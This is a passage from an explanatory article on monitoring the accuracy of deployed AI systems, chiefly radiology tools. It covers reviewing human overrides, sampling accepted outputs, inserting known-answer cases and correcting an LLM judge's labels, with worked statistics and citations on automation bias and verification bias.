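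A fixed set is also better at low volumes. For a system with 100 live cases a month, reviewing a month of overrides is equivalent to running only 57 fresh test cases at a 60% catch rate. The owner could combine several months of overrides, but would then detect a decline later.

Rare conditions cause the same problem even in a busy system. Suppose that 1% of the example system's cases, or 100 a month, are positive, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 87%. Missed positives rise from 10 to 13 a month, and the number of these that people catch rises from 6 to about 8, which is well within normal variation. It would take nearly a year of overrides to provide as much evidence as a test set with 670 positive cases.

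If nobody checks the outputs, there are no overrides to review. For AI that works without supervision, Brady and colleagues suggest periodically checking a random sample of cases against established answers. They also point out that comparing outputs with radiologists' reports may not work for measurements that people can't easily reproduce, or for risk scores that only later events can confirm. For example, a person who sees a predicted five-year risk of 12% can't quickly tell that it should have been 18%.

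The two methods are most useful together when the owner needs to find a cause. If confirmed errors rise and the score on the fixed set falls, the system has probably changed. If only confirmed errors rise, the incoming cases or people's behaviour may have changed, or the fixed set may be too small to show a decline.

### Recording the overrides

To review an override later, experts need the original input, the system's output, the person's replacement and the system version. The owner should also record who made the change and when. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes similar points in its questions for companies that must comply with the human-oversight rules of the European Union's AI Act. The questions include how companies log and trace overrides, and whether people's corrections feed into later updates.

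*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic does this for its own radiology algorithms. For four of them, radiologists click a button to accept the output, send it for rework or reject it. For three algorithms that outline organs or other structures, the clinic also keeps the corrected outlines, which show what the algorithm got wrong. Staff can report errors through a ticket system that sorts them by severity.

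Button clicks can be misleading, however. The Mayo team traced a spike in clicks on one algorithm's results to a new user who had clicked on them by mistake while looking for another algorithm's. Radiologists could also use a result without clicking anything. In *How to Monitor AI in Radiology*, a blog post for a company that sells monitoring software, Balci describes a talk by the radiologist Geraldine Dean. Dean's team studied cases in which the radiologists and the AI were known to have agreed every time, but the radiologists' clicks on an agree-or-disagree button showed only 70% agreement.

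Comparing the system's output with the final decision automatically is therefore safer. This is easy when both are codes or amounts, but a person or a language model has to extract the decision from free-text reports. According to Dean, a language model took three days to process 100,000 cases from one complex tool, while people doing the same work had not finished after 64 days. In a separate study of 1,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs, a language model's figures were closer than the button data to those of four independent radiologists.

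Asking people to explain each override often produces little information. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined overridden drug warnings in two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason in 38% of cases and chose "physician approved override" in another 43%. When they typed a reason, 68% of the entries were meaningless, such as a single repeated letter. A short list of reasons that includes an option for overrides unrelated to accuracy, such as a withdrawn claim, would at least help experts exclude those cases.

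### Deciding who was right

The experts should review only cases they did not handle. Ideally, they see the input and both answers, with the answers in random order and no indication of which came from the system. They then decide whether the system was wrong, the person was wrong, both answers were acceptable or there is too little evidence to tell. The owner needs to decide in advance how to count the last two groups, because counting them differently later could look like a change in accuracy.

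One expert per case may be enough for simple work. Harder cases could follow the scheme that *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* describes for checking radiology reports in Moscow. The system removed patients' personal data before review. If an expert considered a discrepancy significant, a second expert examined the study, and if the two disagreed, a third made the final decision. To check whether the experts' standards have changed, the owner can mix some cases from earlier months into each batch and compare the new verdicts with the old ones.

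A full review can take a lot of work. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 93,326 chest X-rays from five National Health Service trusts. The AI and the final report disagreed on 28,261 of them (30.3%), although the people who wrote the reports could see the AI's findings. Experienced thoracic radiologists or reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of the disagreements and could ask for a further opinion.

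The reviewers found nothing that needed action in 21,511 cases. The other 4,994, or 19% of those reviewed, needed some follow-up, most often by the patient's family doctor. The paper's summary gives this number as 6,750, which appears to include the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed. The categories describe what the patient needed, not whether the AI was right, so neither figure is a count of AI errors.

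To limit the work, Woznitza and colleagues capped reviews of some less serious findings at 1,000 and reviewed 20% of the disagreements about others. For monitoring, a fixed percentage is easier to interpret than a fixed number. If the owner of the example system reviewed a random half of the overrides, confirmed errors would rise from 300 to 390 after the decline, and the review would still be worth about 2,800 fresh test cases. If the owner reviewed a fixed 300 overrides a month, confirmed errors would rise only from about 231 to 245, and the owner would have to multiply the share confirmed by the total number of overrides to see the full increase.

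For the same reason, the owner should track confirmed errors per live case, not per override. In the example, the decline raises confirmed errors per live case by 30%, from 6% to 7.8%, but raises confirmed errors per override by only about 6%, from 77% to 82%. The owner should date each confirmed error by when the system handled the case. Otherwise, clearing a backlog of reviews could look like a sudden rise in errors.

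## What override review misses

Override review detects a slide quickly as long as people keep catching the same share of the system's errors. If they start catching fewer, the extra errors may not show up in the count:

confirmed errors = system's errors × catch rate

At 90% accuracy and a 60% catch rate, the example system has 600 confirmed errors a month. If accuracy slides to 87% while the catch rate drops to 46%, it has 598.

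| Cases per month | 90% accuracy, 60% caught | 87% accuracy, 60% caught | 87% accuracy, 46% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's errors | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Confirmed errors | 600 | 780 | 598 |
| Errors that people accept | 400 | 520 | 702 |
| All overrides | 780 | 954 | 772 |
| Accepted outputs | 9,220 | 9,046 | 9,228 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 4.3% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

The numbers of overrides and confirmed errors are almost the same in the first column as in the last, so no alarm on either count would detect the change. But the errors that people let stand rise by about three-quarters.

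### Errors that people and the system share

The catch rate can fall to 46% without staff becoming less careful. If they still caught 600 of the 1,000 old errors but none of the 300 new ones, they would catch 600 out of 1,300. This could happen if the new errors are on cases that staff also find difficult, or if staff and the system rely on the same outdated rule.

In a milder version, people catch 75% of the 700 errors on easier cases and 25% of the 300 on harder ones, again catching 600 in total. If the decline adds 300 errors, all on harder cases, confirmed errors rise by 75 instead of the 180 expected from the overall catch rate of 60%.

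Shared mistakes can also distort studies of people working with AI. The trade news site DOTmed reports on a study of an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When radiologists found a clot that the AI had missed, adjudicators agreed with them 89.8% of the time. The reported sensitivity of radiologists who had the AI's results was 99.2%. If the adjudicators examined only disagreements, that figure is too high because it leaves out clots that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

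### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is undue reliance on a system's output. A person affected by it accepts errors that they would have noticed working alone. In the talk that Balci describes, Dean said she worried "more about human drift than AI drift".

The best long-term data come from an American hospital system that introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism at eight sites from 2019. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis linked the tool's outputs to the radiologists' reports in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026). In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's positive findings. By the second year the rate had fallen to 12–13%, where it roughly stabilised. The tool's interface improved over the period, but its core functions stayed the same.

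Overrides therefore fell from about 300 to about 120 per 1,000 flagged scans. The radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The researchers also suggest that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to reduce missed diagnoses and liability. The researchers had no independent diagnosis for each scan, so they could not tell these explanations apart. An owner who counted only overrides would have the same problem and could mistake the fall for an improvement in the AI.

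Rejection rates differed widely between radiologists, which the averages don't show. At the 95th percentile, the rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. Monitoring each radiologist separately would be difficult, because one with the median workload read about five of these scans a month and would see only about seven flagged ones a year.

Experiments can give clearer answers because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment in which radiology readers saw a language model's diagnoses and explanations. For a patient with a chest wall mass, the model suggested the wrong tumour but gave a persuasive explanation, and four of five readers accepted it. In another case, three of five readers were wrong at first, and all five chose the correct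 diagnosis after seeing the model's answer. These two cases are illustrative and do not give an overall catch rate.

People can also rely on AI too little. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays and gave the AI's assessments too little weight. An owner therefore has to measure the catch rate for their own system and staff rather than assume one from published studies.

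### New staff and changed workflow

A change in staff can alter the catch rate immediately. The Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, allows a rough estimate of the effect. Its disagreement counts and agreement rates imply that consultants made about 2,000 readings and junior residents about 4,500, which explains most of the difference in how often each group disagreed with the AI in total. The consultants were right and the AI wrong in 7.2% of their readings, compared with 6.2% for the junior residents. The same proportional fall in the example system would lower the catch rate from 60% to about 51%.

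Changes in workflow can have a similar effect. EMJ's *Ethical AI in Radiology* (2026) reports a talk by the radiologist Shelmerdine about an AI pathway that a hospital service withdrew in 2025 despite its apparent success. Staff were cautiously optimistic before the launch, but a month later most of their feedback was negative and concerned disruption and delays. People who are short of time may accept outputs they would otherwise check.

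Overriding also takes more effort than accepting. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an AI tool that flags a thyroid nodule as suspicious when the doctor thinks it is a harmless cyst. To override the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool is right, the doctor may be liable for the delay. A new form or a change in liability rules could therefore lower the catch rate even if people notice just as many errors.

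### Overrides that nobody records

An error that people correct without recording is left out of the count, just like one they miss. After accuracy falls to 87%, people who catch 60% of errors would override 780 of them. If they recorded only 77% of those overrides, the count would stay at 600.

Radiologists may have reasons not to record disagreements with AI. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports that some attendees at a European congress in March 2026 worried that a disagreement could be used against them. Sometimes radiologists also have no AI result to override when they finalise a report. DI Europe's *AI after deployment* notes that results can arrive afterwards.

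Buttons can also record disagreements that never happened. Dean's team found 70% agreement when they counted clicks, but the true figure was 100%. Balci describes this finding without naming a paper or giving the number of cases or readers. The primary source may be *Real-world monitoring of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 paper by Dean, Montañà and colleagues. The Royal College of Radiologists cites it for the advice to monitor people, process and product, but not for the 70% figure. Until the study's design is confirmed, the figure is better treated as a warning than as a typical error rate.

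If the example system's users made the same mistake on 30% of accepted outputs, they would record about 2,770 false disagreements a month on top of the 780 real overrides. The experts could still discard the false ones, but they would have to review more than four times as many cases.

### Why accuracy based on overrides is biased

Suppose the owner of the example system reviews every override and treats all accepted outputs as correct. With 600 confirmed errors in 10,000 cases, accuracy appears to be 94% when it is 90%. If true accuracy then falls to 87% with the lower catch rate, it still appears to be 94%.

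Accuracy estimated from the reviewed cases alone is even further from the true figure. The system was right in only 180 of the 780 overrides (23%) because people mostly overrode wrong outputs. Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. It arises when doctors give a definitive test mainly to patients who already seem likely to have the disease.

The remedy is to have experts also check a random sample of accepted outputs. The owner then scales up the errors in the sample to the whole group:

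total errors = confirmed errors + accepted outputs × (errors in sample ÷ sample size)

A sample of 300 accepted outputs contains about 13 errors before the slide, which gives

600 + 9,220 × (13 ÷ 300) = about 1,000 errors

After the decline with the lower catch rate, the sample contains about 23 errors and the estimated total is about 1,305, so the accuracy estimate correctly falls to 87%. The owner has to keep the 780 overrides and the 300 accepted outputs separate until this step, because pooling them would give an error rate of 57%.

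The sample of accepted outputs has to be random. If experts check only outputs that look suspicious, or only those from staff who volunteer, the same bias returns. The experts should also judge each case without knowing that someone accepted the output, since knowing could influence them.

### How much 300 accepted outputs can detect

The sample corrects the estimate, but 300 cases contain too few errors to detect every decline in accuracy in a single month. A binomial calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 4% for an alarm set at 20 errors.

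| Situation | Errors expected in 300 accepted outputs | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accuracy, 60% caught | 13 | 4% |
| 87% accuracy, 60% caught | 17 | 28% |
| 87% accuracy, 46% caught | 23 | 76% |

If the catch rate stays at 60%, the sample alone usually misses the decline and would need about 1,420 accepted outputs to reach 80% power. But the override review already detects that decline easily. The sample is much more sensitive to the decline that the override review misses, because all of the extra errors are then among the accepted outputs.

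If the baseline is known, an alarm set at an estimated total of about 1,190 errors detects the decline about 80% of the time, whether people catch 60% or 46% of the errors.

Reviewing every override is an inefficient use of experts' time if the owner only wants to know the accuracy. Reviewing all 780 overrides and 300 accepted outputs gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Spreading the same 1,080 reviews randomly over all live cases would reduce it to 0.9. Reviewing about 160 random overrides and 920 random accepted outputs would reduce it to 0.7, provided that the owner scales each sample up to the full group it came from. However, reviewing fewer overrides gives a weaker early warning when the catch rate is stable.

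### Detecting a large fall in the catch rate

The owner can estimate the catch rate by dividing confirmed errors by the estimated total. To plan a sample that can detect a fall, the owner first calculates how the fall would change the share of errors among accepted outputs. If accuracy stays at 90% and the catch rate drops from 60% to 30%, people accept 700 errors instead of 400. There are now 9,520 accepted outputs, so the share of errors rises from 4.3% to 7.4%. The one-sample formula then gives the sample size, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power:

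| Catch rate falls from 60% to | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | Accepted outputs to check |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 5.8% | 1,380 |
| 40% | 6.4% | 709 |
| 30% | 7.4% | 339 |
| 20% | 8.3% | 204 |

A monthly sample of about 340 is therefore enough to detect a halving of the catch rate, but not a fall to 46%. An owner who can check only 100 a month could combine several months' samples, but the warning would come later.

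The number of confirmed errors would also halve, from 600 to 300, but that could mean either that people are catching half as many errors or that the system has improved to 95% accuracy. The owner can tell which by checking the sample of 339 accepted outputs, where they would expect about 25 errors in the first case and seven in the second.

### Inserting known-answer cases into live work

A more direct way to measure the catch rate is to insert known-answer cases that the system gets wrong and count how many of them people override. Airports use a similar method, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then telling the screeners whether they noticed.

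Checking how many inserted errors people catch takes far fewer cases than sampling accepted outputs, because every inserted case contains an error. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 46% takes about 77 inserted cases, compared with 1,380 accepted outputs. Detecting a fall from 60% to 30% takes 19. The owner raises an alarm if people catch seven or fewer of the 19, which gives a 3.5% chance of a false alarm and an 82% chance of detecting the fall.

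The measured catch rate depends on which errors the owner inserts. If they all come from past overrides, somebody has already noticed each of them, and the measured rate will be too high. A mixture of errors from overrides and from the sample of accepted outputs is more realistic. If staff usually catch 60% of the system's errors, about 60% of the inserted ones should come from overrides. The owner also has to replace cases that staff have begun to recognise, and add new kinds of error as they appear.

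Each inserted case takes time away from real work, and a small team may see too few to give a useful result. Staff may also become more alert if the inserted cases make wrong outputs suddenly more common. With 77 inserted cases and about 1,000 real errors a month, that effect is probably small, but it could be large in a department with 50 real errors a month.

In medicine, the method could also harm patients if a false finding entered a real patient's record or an inserted scan delayed an urgent one. The hospital would need fictional patient records and a reliable way to remove each case before anyone acts on it. It should not insert cases when the queue contains emergencies. Staff should know in advance that some cases are inserted, but not which ones, and should agree on who can see individual results. If managers use the results for discipline, staff may start overriding anything doubtful,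 which would raise both the measured catch rate and the number of mistaken overrides.

For training, the College recommends an offline environment in which staff can practise overriding incorrect results without affecting patients. This can show whether staff can recognise an error, but not how often they do so at the end of a busy shift. People who know they are being tested will also probably check more carefully.

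### When AI reports normal X-rays alone

If an AI system reports some cases without a human reader, the catch rate for those cases is zero. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss systems that would identify normal chest X-rays and report them without a human reader. British rules currently prohibit this by requiring a human to sign each report. Hospitals that adopted such a system would lose the usual audits of discrepancies between readers. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists could report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal. They consider adverse-event reports insufficient, since people report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

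The random selection has to be fairly large because missed abnormalities should be rare. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which sensitivity exceeded 99%, with specificity between 28% and 67%. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 4,000 are abnormal, and the AI has 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity. The AI calls 3,040 X-rays normal, and 40 of these (1.3%) are actually abnormal. If sensitivity falls to 98%, that share doubles to 2.6%. Detecting the increase requires checking about 630 randomly chosen X-rays, roughly a fifth of those the AI called normal.

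The radiologists also need to use the same definition of "normal" as the AI. Studies differ on whether it includes harmless chronic changes, so a radiologist with a stricter definition would count correct outputs as errors. Mixing the selected X-rays into the ordinary worklist would make it less obvious that the AI had called them normal. It would also help radiologists keep their sense of what normal looks like, which Nash and colleagues say they may lose if they see only abnormal images.

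### Combining automatic and expert labels

Expert answers are the main cost of all these checks. Dolin and colleagues note that correct answers for live cases are often late, expensive or unavailable, and list substitute labels among the ways to reduce the number needed. For example, a second AI model can act as a judge and label every accepted output as right or wrong. The judge makes mistakes, but experts can measure them on a random sample and correct the result:

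estimated share of errors = judge's share on all accepted outputs + (experts' share − judge's share) on the sample

Suppose the judge marks 500 of the 9,220 accepted outputs as wrong, or 5.4%. In a random sample of 300, it marks 20 as wrong (6.7%) and the experts find 16 errors (5.3%). The judge's share is 1.3 points too high in the sample, and subtracting that from 5.4% gives a corrected estimate of 4.1%. The experts' labels alone would have given 5.3%, because the sample happened to contain a larger share of doubtful cases than the full set.

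The reduction in expert labels depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the experts'. If the judge has labelled many more cases than the experts and the owner weights the judge's labels optimally, the number of expert labels needed falls to about 1 − ρ² times the original. A judge that marks 80% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the correct ones has a correlation of about 0.7, which roughly halves the number needed. Detecting a fall in the catch rate to 46% would then take about 760 expert labels instead of 1,380. At a correlation of 0.3, the reduction is less than a tenth.

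glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a software library, applies this method to a simulated chatbot. Each week, a judge labels 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. The judge overstates the rate of false statements by 10 points. While the true rate stayed at 28% for 50 weeks, the corrected estimate ended at 29.9% and never triggered an alarm for exceeding 30%.

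In a second simulation, the true rate began to climb after week 15 and eventually reached 63%. The alarm came in week 38, when the rate was already about 55%, even though the tutorial allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. The alarm was late partly because the method averages each new week with all the earlier ones. With only 20 human labels a week, a judge can't make up for a slow alarm rule.

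The judge also needs a source of information that doesn't depend on the person's decision. Language models can extract diagnoses from radiology reports cheaply, and *Who labels best?* tested this on 2,923 reports of CT scans for pulmonary embolism. But *LLMs improve pulmonary embolism CT labelling* explains that the correct answers in that study came from the text of the reports, not from the scans. If a radiologist accepts a wrong AI output and writes it into the report, a model that labels the report perfectly will count the output as correct. The experts who check the random sample therefore have to look at the scans.
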